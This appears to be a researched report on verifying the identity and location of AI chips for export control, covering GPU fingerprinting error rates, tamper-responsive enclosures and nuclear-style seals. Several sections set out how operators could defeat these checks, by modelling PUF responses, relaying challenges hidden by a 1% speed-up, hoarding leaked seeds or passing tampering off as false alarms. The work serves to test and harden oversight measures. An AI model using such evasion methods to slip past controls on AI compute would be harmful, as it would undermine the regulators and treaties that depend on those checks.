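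Identification gets harder as the fleet grows, because each additional GPU might happen to be a closer match than the right one. With 24 GPUs, a single run was wrong about 1.2% of the time. If each of the 23 wrong GPUs independently had the same chance of being a closer match, that chance would be about 1 in 1,900. At that rate, the closest match among 10,000 GPUs would be right less than 1% of the time. But all the errors might instead have come from a few disturbed runs that would have failed in a fleet of any size, in which case accuracy would stay near 98.8%. The published accuracy figures fit both explanations.

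Verification doesn't have this problem, because the verifier compares the reply only with GPU 4,711's record. But the verifier needs a threshold, the maximum distance at which it will accept a reply. Suppose GPU 4,711's reply is 900 away from its own record and at least 1,100 from every other GPU's. Identification gives the right answer, because 900 is the smallest distance. Verification with a threshold of 800 would wrongly reject the reply. Raising the threshold to 1,200 would fix that, but the verifier would then also accept some replies from other GPUs.

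Another weakness of identification is that it always picks the closest registered GPU, so it would name one even if an unregistered GPU answered. A test of verification would have to report how often the verifier rejects genuine GPUs and how often it accepts other GPUs. Tee and Happel show that distances within a GPU are generally smaller than distances between GPUs, but they don't choose a threshold or report either error rate.

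Laor and colleagues had to choose a threshold when they added their fingerprint to an existing tracking program. They found that two measurements less than 0.65 apart on their own scale almost certainly came from the same device. But they decided not to rely on distance alone, because a small percentage of different devices were also close together, which might have produced too many false matches.

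Running the program more than once can reduce the errors, depending on how the results are combined. Suppose a single run wrongly rejects 1% of genuine GPUs and wrongly accepts 0.1% of other GPUs. These rates are invented, and the table assumes that errors in different runs are independent.

| Rule for accepting a GPU | Genuine GPUs rejected, per 100,000 | Other GPUs accepted, per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
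| One run passes | 1,000 | 100 |
| At least one of two runs passes | 10 | 200 |
| Both of two runs pass | 1,990 | 0.1 |
| At least two of three runs pass | 30 | 0.3 |

Tee and Happel's paired method is closest to the second rule, since it uses the better of two runs. That rule helps honest operators, but it also gives dishonest ones two chances to pass. Requiring two passes out of three makes it less likely that an honest operator fails or a dishonest one passes, but it takes a third run.

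The improvement would be smaller if errors weren't independent. A GPU whose behaviour had changed since enrolment might fail all three runs, and two physically very similar GPUs might pass for each other every time. Using a different seed for each run would probably help tell similar GPUs apart, since they would have to match on several races, but nobody has measured how much it would help.

Larger tests could settle much of this. Researchers would need about 37,000 paired checks without an error to show, with the same confidence, that the paired method's error rate is below 1 in 10,000. That would take only about 60 hours of GPU time, plus time for enrolment. But the checks would have to cover thousands of different H200s, which a cloud company or Nvidia could arrange much more easily than two researchers renting GPUs on a marketplace.

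## Can a physical fingerprint be forged, relayed or lost?

A fingerprint check is secure only if nobody can produce the right response in time without live access to the chip. Tee and Happel set this condition for their race to a counter and admit it is hard to meet. It must hold even if the operator has a copy of the fingerprinting program and knows how other GPUs responded to the same seed.

An operator who has moved a chip could try to forge its response, either by recording responses in advance or by predicting them. The operator could also relay the seed to the real chip and save enough time on the computation to make up for the signal's extra travel time. Even if nobody cheats, a chip might change so much over the years that it no longer matches its recorded fingerprint.

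### Predicting a chip's responses

Researchers have predicted the responses of some PUFs without copying any hardware. In an arbiter PUF, two signals race through a row of switches, and the circuit returns 1 or 0 depending on which arrives first. Each bit of the challenge sets one switch, which either passes the signals straight through or swaps their paths. With 64 switches there are 2⁶⁴ possible challenges, too many for anyone to record every response.

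But the delays along the way simply add up. The gap between the two arrivals is

Δ = *w*₁*φ*₁ + *w*₂*φ*₂ + … + *w*₆₅*φ*₆₅

Each *φ* is +1 or −1, and anyone can work it out from the challenge. Each *w* is a fixed number that depends on the chip's manufacturing differences. The response is 1 if Δ is positive and 0 otherwise, so 65 unknown numbers determine all 2⁶⁴ responses. A machine-learning program guesses these numbers, compares the responses they predict with real ones, and adjusts the guesses until the two agree. *Physical Unclonable Function-based Key Sharing for IoT Security* (2018) reports predicting an arbiter PUF's responses with up to 99% accuracy after 1,000 challenges.

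Designers responded with more complicated circuits, and attackers then turned to neural networks. *Unified Framework for Qualifying Security Boundary of PUFs Against Machine Learning Attacks* (2026) cites modelling attacks from 2010 onwards and several designs meant to resist them. *Linear and non-linear machine learning attacks on physical unclonable functions* (2023) also cites attacks that use lasers or measure a circuit's power and timing.

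A modelling attack needs many responses to learn from. Some designers therefore read out the responses they need and then blow a fuse, so that nobody can query the circuit again. Nvidia can't do this with a fingerprint that comes from running a program, because customers buy GPUs to run their own programs.

### Does the result carry over to GPUs?

It carries over most clearly to maps of memory delays. Alpay and Başaran measured 36,352 delays on an L40, one from each of its 142 SMs to each of 256 memory locations. They found that a formula with two numbers for each SM and two for each location, about 800 in total, accounts for 98% of the variation.

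The formula's predictions would typically be wrong by about 2.7 cycles, judging by the reported spread. A strict verifier could notice this, since repeated measurements differ by less than 0.01 cycles. But an operator wouldn't need the formula, because a small computer could store the whole table of delays, which is about 145 kilobytes, and return any part of it on request.

The responses from Tee and Happel's race are harder to tabulate. If seeds are 32-bit numbers, as in their simplified code, running every seed on one GPU would take about 395 years. Using more GPUs wouldn't help, because each GPU gives its own responses.

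It is not known whether a model could predict the race. As in an arbiter PUF, the outcome depends on small differences in speed that stay much the same from run to run. A GPU also reveals far more per query, because each round gives the order of 132 SMs, while an arbiter PUF gives a single bit. But the requests pass through caches and schedulers that Nvidia doesn't document, and one request can delay another, so there may be no simple sum like the one for the arbiter PUF.

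Part of the outcome is also random. *SAGE* (Ivanov, Rothenberger and colleagues, 2022), a system for checking what code a GPU is running, used races between the cores of an Nvidia A100 to generate random numbers, and the output passed standard tests of randomness. A forger can't predict this random part, but doesn't have to match it exactly, because the real chip can't repeat it either and the verifier's threshold has to allow for the variation.

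### Copying without opening the chip

If a working model existed, copying a fingerprint would cost an operator much less per chip than extracting a key. The operator can query its own chip as often as it likes. At 2.9 seconds a run, it can collect 1,000 responses in 48 minutes and almost 30,000 in a day. It doesn't have to open the package, and the chip is undamaged when it goes to the buyer.

In the profit formula for key extraction, the chance of destroying the chip (*p*) would be zero, and the cost per chip (*c*) would be the price of some hours of GPU time. Nobody knows how much it would cost to develop the method (*F*), or whether any amount of research would succeed. One success could expose every chip of the same model, much as a software flaw that reveals keys would.

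The operator could also keep one H200 at the approved site to help impersonate the others. All H200s have the same basic design, so a model might only need to learn how two chips differ and adjust one chip's response to look like the other's. The remaining H200 could run the program almost 30,000 times a day and might answer for thousands of diverted chips. The verifier could prevent this by challenging all the chips at once, because one GPU can't finish thousands of runs in 2.9 seconds.

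### A 1% speed-up hides 2,900 km

An operator who can't forge a response can still relay one from the real chip. The fingerprint is then genuine because the real chip runs the program, and only the extra travel time could reveal the relay.

If the operator made Tee and Happel's program run 1% faster, it would save 29 ms, enough time for a signal in optical fibre to travel 2,900 km and back. A relay between Kuala Lumpur and Shenzhen adds about 25 ms, so a saving of 0.9% would hide the delay.

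Finding a 1% speedup is probably not hard. Tee and Happel mention overclocking (running the chip above its normal speed) and rewriting the program. Ivanov and colleagues found that machine code from their own tool ran about 230% faster than the same program compiled with Nvidia's tools at the highest setting. The race might gain much less from rewriting because it spends time on deliberate waits, but some of those waits, or the warm-up before the race, might be unnecessary.

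The operator may not need to do anything unusual to the chip. *Not All GPUs Are Created Equal* reports that the V100s in one air-cooled computing centre ran at 1,300–1,440 MHz during a heavy calculation, below their maximum of 1,530 MHz. Better cooling or a lighter load might recover part of the difference. The time for the same calculation varied by 9% between chips. If a verifier set a single time limit that even the slowest chip could meet, the fastest could have about 260 ms to spare, enough to relay from anywhere on Earth. The variation was only about 1% for a task limited by memory speed, and nobody has published the variation for the race. The verifier would be safer measuring each chip's running time at enrolment.

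Ivanov and colleagues show that a computation can take nearly the same time on every run. Their program computes a checksum, a number that depends on every part of the program's code, in an average of 0.494 seconds, with a standard deviation of 0.9 ms. They set the alarm at 2.5 standard deviations above the average, a delay equivalent to about 230 km of distance. Adding one instruction to a 428-instruction loop triggered it. An attacker has little room to speed the program up, because it already uses 99% of the GPU's peak performance.

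That approach doesn't transfer easily to fingerprints. Any A100 would compute the same checksum, so the checksum can't identify an individual chip. Tee and Happel's race can identify one, but only one thread per SM takes part at a time, which leaves most of the GPU idle. Ivanov and colleagues also assume that the verifier knows the GPU's clock speed, which an operator could change.

*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* uses another kind of timed task, in which each step needs the result of the previous one. Extra processors can't speed it up, but a faster clock can. Again, every chip gives the same answer. The paper presents its timings as heuristic indicators of how a GPU is being used and does not claim that they fully resist an adversary.

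### Shorter functions and repeated measurements

As with attestations, averaging many runs doesn't help against an operator who makes every run faster. A shorter program leaves less time to save:

| Function | Time per run | Distance hidden by saving 1% | Saving needed to hide the Shenzhen relay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tee and Happel's race | 2.9 s | 2,900 km | 0.9% |
| Alpay and Alpay's memory map | 2.5 s | 2,500 km | 1% |
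| Ivanov and colleagues' checksum | 0.494 s | 494 km | 5% |
| Laor and colleagues' race | 0.15 s | 150 km | 17% |
| A hundredth of Tee and Happel's race | 0.029 s | 29 km | 86% |

The 0.15-second race is a prototype that Laor and colleagues ran in a web browser. It identified PCs with 98% accuracy, but the test covered only ten PCs with older Intel graphics. Still, it suggests that a useful fingerprint can take less than a second.

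The verifier could also split a long race into short pieces and send each new seed only after receiving the reply to the last one. With 100 pieces of 29 ms, the relay to Shenzhen would add 25 ms to every piece, or 2.5 seconds in total. Making the program 1% faster would still save only 29 ms in total. The operator couldn't start the next piece early, because it wouldn't have the seed.

In theory, this looks like the best way to make the timing usable, but the GPU might settle into a different state during each pause, and Tee and Happel's program needs a warm-up before it starts. Someone would have to test whether such short pieces are still distinctive and have steady timing.

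### Timing something else

A simpler idea is to let the chip take its 2.9 seconds and then time a quick exchange of messages. The verifier then needs proof that the chip with the right fingerprint also sent the quick replies. Brands and Chaum's distance-bounding protocol uses a signature for this, but a fingerprint scheme has no signature because it is meant to work without trusting a key in the chip.

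Suppose the fingerprinting program picks a secret random number and uses it to answer the timed messages. The program runs on the operator's GPU in Shenzhen, so the operator can read the number and send it to a cheap computer in Kuala Lumpur, which can then answer the messages in time.

In Ivanov and colleagues' design, the GPU and the verifier agree on a key that the operator can't read, once the checksum has shown that the right program is running. But their verifier is a protected program inside the same computer, only about 500 nanoseconds from the GPU, and its protection comes from Intel's hardware and attestation keys. Nvidia's confidential computing could also hide the number, but the verifier would then have to trust the device identity key. Both options again depend on a key that someone with physical access might extract.

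### Does a fingerprint close the relay gap?

Alpay and Alpay acknowledge that an operator could fool network timing with a relay, but they argue that the fingerprint "closes that gap" because a device standing in for the registered GPU can't reproduce that GPU's map of memory delays.

This is a good argument against a decoy that sends its own map, such as a different GPU left in the rack. It doesn't work against a relay, because the relayed map comes from the registered GPU. In the location tests, the server answered the network probes without using its GPU, so an operator could keep the server in Kuala Lumpur and have it forward the mapping program to the GPU in Shenzhen. The hashes would still be correct, and the procedure doesn't limit how long the map takes to arrive.

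If the verifier also timed the map, the operator would have to hide 25 ms in a run of about 2.5 seconds, which requires shortening the run by 1%.

The operator may not even need the GPU in Shenzhen. Alpay and Alpay's certificate contains hashes of the program, its settings and the results, but no fresh challenge from the verifier, so a server could return an old map with a little noise added. They describe the certificate as a check "for cooperative hosts", which smugglers are not, so the claim about relays does not hold for export control.

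### When the chip changes

Most of the evidence on stability covers hours or weeks, while an AI chip may stay in service for years. Alpay and Başaran kept an L40 fully loaded for an hour, and the average delay of its SMs drifted by at most 0.08 cycles. The finer detail of the delays was less stable. They had trained a classifier on an idle GPU to identify SMs from their delays, and its accuracy fell from 99.2% to 8.5% when the GPU was busy. Training it on a busy GPU brought accuracy back to 91.4%.

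That classifier distinguished SMs within a GPU, so the result doesn't mean a busy GPU would fail an identity check. But it does suggest that verifiers should enrol and check a GPU under the same load. The operator might have to pause its work for each check, which would take only about 3 seconds a day if all its chips paused together.

Restarting a device can affect its fingerprint more than hours of heavy use. When Laor and colleagues restarted ten fingerprinted PCs, their classifier identified the right one only 50.3% of the time. Some PCs kept the same fingerprint, while others had a new one after every restart. These PCs had graphics built into the main processor, so an H200 might keep a more stable fingerprint, but Tee and Happel have yet to test restarts or transport.

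Temperature and voltage affect how fast circuits switch. Laor and colleagues found no effect from temperature between 26.4 °C and 37 °C, but they didn't test outside that range or control the voltage. Temperatures differed by at least 30 °C between GPUs in the air-cooled centres covered by *Not All GPUs Are Created Equal*. The operator can also change the voltage on purpose. Ivanov and colleagues rejected existing GPU-based PUFs for their own system because they either required a reset or depended on settings that an adversary controls.

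Transistors also slow down over years of use, at different rates. *AI Benchmark Democratization and Carpentry* (2025) says that a GPU's performance relative to others stays consistent over time, which is encouraging for fingerprinting, and that differences between GPUs are growing as transistors shrink, so newer chips may be easier to tell apart. But both statements concern overall speed, and a fingerprint depends on much smaller differences.

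Software updates can alter a fingerprint without any change to the chip. The accuracy of Laor and colleagues' method fell from about 90% to 60% when the Chrome browser moved from version 80 to 81, and training on both versions restored it. A new GPU driver or new firmware could have a similar effect on an H200. Alpay and Başaran's two L40s had different drivers, which may have caused some of the difference between the maps. Repairs may have a larger effect, because switching off a faulty memory channel presumably changes the route some requests take.

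Tee and Happel suggest predicting such changes and correcting for them, or enrolling each chip under a range of conditions. Enrolling under a range of conditions multiplies the enrolment time, which is already long. With a single map, the verifier could also update the record a little after each successful check. That doesn't work for one-use seeds, because the records for the unused seeds all date from before the sale and become more outdated over time.

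A dishonest operator could also sell GPU A, put an unregistered H200 in its place, and claim that a repair had changed the fingerprint. If the verifier accepted this and enrolled the new fingerprint, its records would list the substitute as GPU A. Before enrolling a chip again, the verifier therefore needs other evidence that it is the same chip, such as a valid signature or an inspection of the repair. If 1% of 10,000 chips needed enrolling again each year, the verifier would need such evidence in 100 cases a year.

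### Keeping the records secret

Unlike a registry of public keys, which can be published without helping anyone forge a signature, a registry of fingerprints has to stay secret for as long as the chips are in use. Anyone who obtained the seeds and responses for a GPU could impersonate it from a laptop, without ever having had access to the GPU.

Leaking only the seeds would be almost as bad. An operator with the 1,825 seeds for five years of daily checks could run them all in 88 minutes and store the responses. The operator could then sell the chip the same afternoon and still send the verifier correct answers for five years.

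Seeds can also leak through normal use. Tee and Happel propose generating a set of seeds and running the same set on every GPU. If the verifier sends seed 58 to GPU A in March and plans to send it to GPU B in June, an operator who has both can run the seed on GPU B in March and save the response. The operator can then sell GPU B in April and submit the saved response in June. Operators could also tell each other which seeds they have received. To prevent this, the verifier has to use different seeds for each chip or send each seed to the whole fleet at the same time.

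The supply of seeds can run out early. Every failed connection uses one up, because the operator may have seen the seed before the connection failed. If an operator claimed four network faults before each successful daily check, a five-year supply would last one year. The verifier would have to limit retries and count repeated faults as missed checks.

A verifier can't safely enrol more seeds over the network, because the operator would see each new seed and could store the response, making the seed useless for a later check. The verifier could also be enrolling a forgery. An inspector would have to run the new seeds on equipment that the operator can't monitor, which would take as long as the first enrolment.

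### Undisclosed functions

Tee and Happel accept that it may be hard to prove any one fingerprinting function secure. They suggest developing many functions and keeping some secret. Even an operator who had learned to forge every known function would then risk getting a secret one in the next check.

The surprise would help against forgery. An operator who has already sold the chip can't collect its responses to a new function, so the operator would fail the first check that used one. The operator would also have had no time to rewrite the program to run faster. But a relay would still produce the right fingerprint, because the real chip can run a new program as easily as an old one, and an overclocked chip would probably run it faster too.

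Cryptographers usually assume that an attacker knows everything about a system except the key. If a key leaks, its owner can replace it and keep the system. An undisclosed function stays secret only until its first use, because it has to run on the operator's hardware, where the operator can copy and study it. The verifier therefore has a limited supply of secret functions, and someone has to measure every chip with each of them before the sale. A single leak from the laboratory or factory could expose a function for the whole fleet.

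The functions may be less independent than they seem, because they would all measure the same silicon. A good model of the delays inside one chip might predict its responses to several of them. Secrecy would also be awkward under a treaty, since a state might refuse to run a rival's unexplained program on its most valuable computers.

Undisclosed functions are still a reasonable extra defence for export control, because a single failed check is enough for the regulator to start an investigation. They can't replace evidence that at least one function resists a determined attack.

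### Adversarial tests still missing

Tee and Happel's published results come from GPUs whose operators weren't trying to cheat. Tee and Happel say that establishing security would probably take several rounds of attack and improvement, and that inside knowledge of how GPUs work would help greatly. The speed and relay tests below should come first, because they need only a few GPUs and could rule out a design before anyone pays to enrol a large fleet.

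1. **Speed.** Specialists try to make the function run faster by rewriting it, overclocking the chip and improving the cooling. They report the fastest time at which the fingerprint still matches, and how much normal running times vary.
2. **Relay.** The testers move some GPUs about 2,500 km from the approved site and leave others in place. A verifier who doesn't know which are which has to find the ones that have moved.
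3. **Modelling.** Attackers get several H200s and a month of unlimited queries. The testers then take the GPUs away and send 1,000 new seeds. They count how many forged responses pass at a threshold that rejects, say, no more than 1 in 1,000 genuine ones.
4. **Impersonation.** The attackers keep one H200 and try to make it answer for another of the same model, using everything they recorded before the other one left.
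5. **Change.** The testers enrol several hundred GPUs, then restart them, ship them, move them between servers, update their drivers, repair some, and run them at full load for at least a year. Some operators secretly swap chips and blame a repair, and the verifier has to tell the swapped chips from the ones that have really changed.

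## Can tampering be prevented or made visible?

An attacker who has months alone with an AI chip will get through almost any barrier around it. A protective enclosure therefore also needs a sensor that detects a breach, a response that makes the breach useless to the attacker, and a record that an inspector can check later.

Suppose the H100 in Malaysia sits in a metal box with a fine wire mesh in its walls. A small circuit inside the box keeps measuring the mesh's electrical resistance. If a technician drills into the box, the drill cuts a wire, the resistance changes, and within milliseconds the circuit erases the GPU's identity key. The GPU then can't sign its next reply to the regulator, and an inspector sent to investigate sees the hole in the box.

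Today's H100 stores its key in fuses, so for this to work, the designers would have to either move the key to memory that a circuit can wipe or find a way to blow the remaining fuses.

A tamper-evident box only shows that someone has drilled into it, while a tamper-responsive box reacts to the drilling. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, expect tamper-evident boxes to be quicker and simpler to build, since they probably need no battery or self-destruct mechanism. But such a box is useful only if someone can inspect it and the verifier can accept learning of a breach afterwards.

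Erasing the key stops the operator from making a decoy, but the GPU can still compute, and a buyer in China may not care whether it can sign. Permanently disabling the GPU would hurt a smuggler more. At the invented prices used earlier for key extraction, smuggling was profitable only if at least 69% of the chips survived. An enclosure that disabled a third of the GPUs that smugglers tried to open would therefore make smuggling unprofitable, even if they extracted the keys from all the others.

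But no enclosure can stop a smuggler from shipping the whole box unopened from Malaysia to Shenzhen and relaying its replies. The regulator still needs a timed location check, which depends on the key that the enclosure is meant to protect.

### Certified enclosures

FIPS 140-3, a US government standard for devices that hold cryptographic keys, has four levels of physical protection. Roughly, they are:

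| Level | Physical protection | What it would mean for a boxed GPU |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary commercial construction | Anyone can open the box unnoticed |
| 2 | An opaque cover, with seals or coatings that show tampering | An inspector may see that someone has opened it |
| 3 | A strong enclosure that erases the keys when someone opens a cover or door | Lifting the lid erases the key, but drilling through a wall might not |
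| 4 | Sensors on all sides that detect any penetration and erase the keys, plus protection against abnormal voltage and temperature | Drilling through a wall erases the key too |

Banks keep their keys in devices of this kind, called hardware security modules. According to *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), IBM and Private Machines sold the only four devices with a Level 4 rating. Nobody has publicly broken any of the four, although researchers broke an older IBM model.

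That record is encouraging but hard to interpret, because the makers publish little about their sensors, and a state that had found a way past them would have no reason to announce it. *Technical Options* judges that states can probably defeat the best current enclosures. The cost per device, which is what matters for smuggling, is unknown. A method that costs $100,000 per device would be useless to a smuggler whose GPUs sell for $45,000, though an intelligence agency might pay that much once.

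In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) drafted requirements for AI companies that expect attacks with budgets of up to $1 billion from the most capable states. They want at least FIPS 140-3 Level 3 for the devices that encrypt traffic between sites, and tamper protection for the AI chips' computing cores and memory. They also warn that such features take years to develop, so customers have to ask chipmakers for them while a chip's design can still change.

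### Where to put the wall

A wall around the chip itself could be in place from early in the supply chain, and an attacker would probably need a focused ion beam or similar equipment to alter the circuits behind it. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes building thousands of independent security blocks into the silicon across each chip to prevent unauthorised use, so that an attacker would have no single part to disable. Each block would need fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would need fewer than 400 million, a small share of the tens of billions in an advanced chip. But no existing chip has these blocks, and nobody can add them after manufacture.

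A box around the circuit board that carries the GPU could suit existing products, and technicians could still replace a faulty GPU by swapping the whole box. A box around the server would also enclose the main processor and its memory. The TEE.fail attack used a cheap interposer between the two, so the attacker would have had to breach such a box to install it.

Larger boxes are probably easier to design, because they don't have to fit closely around a particular chip. But anyone who gets into the box can reach every GPU inside, and technicians have to open it more often. The table below assumes that 3 in 100 GPUs fail each year, as in the earlier example of an operator reporting dead chips, and that each GPU costs $30,000.

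| GPUs in one enclosure | Chance that at least one fails within a year | Value of the GPUs behind one wall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (a board) | 3% | $30,000 |
| 8 (a typical server) | 22% | $240,000 |
| 72 (a large rack) | 89% | $2.2 million |

The operator of a rack like that would eventually have to open it or leave dead GPUs inside. *Technical Options* suggests including spares, as makers of solid-state drives do with memory. If failures are independent, a rack would have to start with about 90 GPUs to be 95% sure of still having 72 working after five years. The extra 18 would cost $540,000. Spares also work better in some networks than others. In Nvidia's 72-GPU rack, the GPUs connect through central switches, so the system can route around a dead one. Google's chips connect to their neighbours in a grid, where a dead chip is harder to work around.

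### Heat and cables

A bank's security module gives off little heat, while a single Nvidia B200 gives off up to 1,200 W. If the wall is between the chip and its cooler, all that heat has to pass through the wall. The temperature difference across it is

Δ*T* = (power ÷ area) × thickness ÷ conductivity

Petrie and colleagues calculated a temperature difference of 42 °C across 2 cm of copper for a 700 W chip with an area of 820 mm². With the outer surface at 20 °C, the chip would run at 62 °C, which a GPU can tolerate. A B200 gives off more heat but spreads it over two pieces of silicon. If each piece is about 820 mm², the difference would be 37 °C. Copper can therefore carry the heat, provided that the cooling system keeps the outside of the wall cool and the sensors in the wall don't block the heat flow.

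If the cooler is inside the box, the heat still needs a way out. Air cooling needs openings, which an attacker can put tools through. One idea is to fill the openings with metal-coated foam that lets air through but leaves no straight path, and to use radio waves inside the box to detect any change in the foam's shape. Liquid cooling could use a closed loop inside the box that passes its heat to a second loop outside.

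If the verifier also wants to protect data from the operator, the GPU has to encrypt any data that crosses the wall. *Technical Options* estimates that encrypting an H100's traffic with its host computer would take about 0.5% of its computing power. Encrypting traffic with other GPUs would take about 3%, and traffic with its own memory 11%, so there is good reason to keep the memory inside the wall. A regulator that only wants to know each GPU's identity and location can skip this encryption, because the GPU's signed replies are already safe from alteration.

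### A second processor in the box

Petrie and colleagues propose Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (FlexHEG), a design that puts a small secure processor next to the AI chip, inside a tamper-responsive enclosure. All data to or from the AI chip passes through this processor, which can record what the chip computes, sign statements about it, and block work that breaks an agreed rule, such as a limit on the size of a training run. Changing the rules would take signatures from several parties, so no government could do it alone. In a later version, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), tampering always erases the keys, and disabling the AI chip is optional.

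Identity and location checks need only a small part of this. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes adding a second processor alongside an existing chip, which could answer timed challenges from landmarks. A dedicated processor should be able to reply much faster than a GPU that takes about a second to attest, so the delay added by a relay would be detectable.

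A rival state might also find a separate processor easier to trust. According to *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), nobody knows how to image an advanced chip's dozens of layers without destroying it, or how to prove that two such chips are identical. A Chinese inspector who took apart one H100 would therefore learn little about any other. But inspectors can reliably image single-layer chips with much larger features. If engineers could make the secure processor that simple, each side could check it against a published design. Petrie and colleagues also suggest installing three processors from different manufacturers and accepting the majority result when they disagree.

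The drawback is that the key now identifies the processor, not the GPU. If a smuggler could separate the two, the processor could stay in Malaysia and answer every challenge while the GPU ran in Shenzhen. Smugglers could also steal GPUs in transit to the factory that puts them in boxes. Petrie and colleagues propose cryptographically pairing each GPU with its own processor, so that the GPU can't run without it. This requires changing the GPU, which makes the design harder to add to existing chips.

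### What exists so far

Level 4 security modules are on sale, but an equivalent for AI chips is still mostly a proposal. Alongside their 2024 report, Petrie and colleagues described work on a FlexHEG prototype made from off-the-shelf parts for less than $5,000. They intended it as a starting point for other researchers and said it wouldn't meet all their security requirements. Researchers also built a prototype of the radio sensor but tested it only against metal probes.

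In November 2024, *Mechanisms to Verify* estimated that engineers could design and test one version of FlexHEG in less than two years. There seems to have been no public test of a complete device since. In July 2025, Baker and colleagues still listed tamper-proof server enclosures as an open research problem, and *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) lists enclosures for AI chips among proposed solutions.

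TamperSec, the company Happel is affiliated with, is developing enclosures for AI hardware. In the company's job advertisement on the forum LessWrong, jonathan h writes that its product prevents even nanometre-scale changes to AI chips. The advertisement includes no test results.

Researchers have tested one part of the sequence, the response, on real GPUs. The BSides Las Vegas talk *Thwarting Key Extraction and Supply Chain attacks by Detonating GPUs* (2025) reported eight attempts to physically destroy Nvidia P100 GPUs. Four destroyed the chip. One knocked the chip off its board, which might still let a laboratory read information from it. The other three left the chip intact or had little or no clear effect.

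The talk describes the method as reliable when set up correctly, but the trials used different set-ups, and the two best were tried once each. The tests also didn't include a tamper sensor, so they don't show that a breach would trigger the destruction in time. A seller would also need permits and would have to convince data-centre staff that the product was safe to work beside.

Independent attacks would be better evidence than any of the evidence above. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes a plan for Lucid to build a verification system and a government-funded institute to try to defeat it, including by physical tampering. The institute would write its test plan without showing it to Lucid, and the two would agree beforehand to publish the results even if they are bad. One goal is to detect when someone moves GPUs without permission.

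### False alarms and flat batteries

A tamper sensor that is too sensitive will destroy honest owners' property. Petrie and colleagues list a tolerable false-alarm rate as a design requirement, but leave the exact rate to be determined by testing. GPUs are a difficult case because their temperature changes with their workload, which may alter the sensors' readings.

If 1 enclosure in 1,000 had a false alarm each year, a fleet of ten million separately boxed GPUs would have 10,000 false alarms a year. If each alarm disabled a $30,000 GPU, the owners would lose $300 million a year. Erasing only a key would spare the GPUs, but someone would have to inspect and re-enrol 10,000 of them each year.

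A dishonest operator could pass off tampering as false alarms. With 10,000 GPUs, it could expect about ten false alarms a year, so it might open ten boxes and blame the sensors. A tamper-responsive box therefore still needs to keep a visible record of damage, and the verifier should issue a new key only after someone has examined the box's walls.

Loss of power can also cause false alarms. The sensors need a battery, because otherwise an attacker could unplug the box before opening it. The attacker could also wait for the battery to run down, so in Petrie and colleagues' design the box treats a dead battery as tampering. An honest owner who stores a GPU for too long could therefore lose the use of it. Batteries of the same age tend to fail at around the same time, which could disable a whole shipment. A battery outside the box could be replaced, and *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying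 Responsible AI Development* suggests supplying power during transport, much as shippers refrigerate food.

An attacker who found a way to trigger the tamper sensors remotely, or who heated a data centre until the sensors reacted, might also cause thousands of GPUs to disable themselves at once. Erasing keys is the safer response for export control, because a regulator can replace a key and a missing signature is enough to start an investigation. Disabling the chip makes more sense if a stolen chip would be so dangerous that the parties accept losing some that are used legitimately.

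### Seals from nuclear inspections

Tamper-evident seals need no battery, and a faulty one doesn't destroy anything. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states don't divert nuclear material to weapons, has used them for decades. One common type is a wire with its ends sealed inside a small metal cap. The IAEA photographs unique marks inside each cap before issuing the seal. An inspector later removes the seal and takes it back to the agency, where staff compare the marks with the photographs.

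Seals can fail even when they look intact. In the 1990s Roger Johnston and Anthony Garcia at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, studied 94 kinds of seal, many of them in wide use. They found quick, cheap, low-tech ways to get past all 94 without the usual inspection revealing it. *Technical Options* also notes that people can apparently break some Cold War seals.

It nevertheless argues that an operator would struggle to tamper with a large fraction of a data centre's chips unnoticed. That is plausible for a treaty concerned with thousands of chips, if outsiders also watch the building. The argument is less convincing for export control, where an operator controls the building, has months to practise, and can profit from a few hundred GPUs. Johnston and Garcia's results suggest that defeating each seal can take little effort.

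*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a proposal for checking AI computing between parties that don't trust each other, therefore requires guards, controlled access and inspections as well as seals, PUFs or signing keys to defend against tampering. In effect, the data centre becomes the outermost enclosure. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* proposes equipping the data centre with tamper-evident cameras that outsiders can access.

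### Recognising the original seal

Someone could replace a broken seal or move the GPU from a cut-open box to a new one, so the inspector has to authenticate the seal or box as well as the chip. A serial number isn't enough for this, because the smugglers allegedly got around serial numbers with a hair dryer.

A random pattern is much harder to reproduce. *Verification for International AI Governance* mentions sticking glitter to the chip and photographing it as a cheap option for a chip registry that relies on occasional inspections. Nobody controls where the flakes land, so each seal is different. At the next inspection, the inspector takes a new photograph and compares it with the first.

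Suppose a seal is 10 mm square and has 100 flakes, and the camera can locate each flake to within 0.1 mm. The seal then has 10,000 possible positions, of which the flakes fill 1%. If someone made a new seal with 100 flakes, about one of them would match the old photograph by chance. The chance of ten or more matches is about 1 in 13 million. The inspector could demand 50 matches and still accept an original seal that had lost almost half its flakes.

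These odds apply to a seal made at random, but a forger who has the photograph could try to print a copy. The flakes in a real seal lie at different angles, so they glint differently as the light moves, unlike a flat print. To detect a print, the inspector can take several photographs with light from different directions. The inspector also has to take them in person with a trusted camera, since a picture from the operator could be an old one.

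Glitter would also identify dead GPUs, which can't sign anything. If an operator sold a working GPU and presented a dead one under the sold GPU's serial number, the inspector would see that the glitter pattern didn't match.

The seal has to break when anyone tries to move it, because a seal removed intact will still match its photograph wherever it ends up. It also has to cover every way in. An intact seal on the lid doesn't show whether anyone got in through the base, and the inspector can't check the silicon afterwards for alterations.

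An enclosure with a built-in PUF applies the same idea to the whole wall. The box derives a key from the electrical properties of the mesh on every side, which differ slightly between boxes. Drilling a hole changes these properties, so the box can no longer derive the key. A replacement box would produce a different key, which the verifier could detect over a network. The properties persist without power, so the box needs no battery in storage.

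Deriving the key may take seconds, however, which is too slow to stop an attacker who breaks in while the GPU is running and the key is already in its circuits. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms* describes a design that switches to continuous monitoring once it has derived the key, and erases the key if the readings change. An attacker might still try to read the key through the wall without disturbing the mesh. *Technical Options* suggests arranging the circuits so that nobody can reach the wires that carry the key without first destroying the pattern.

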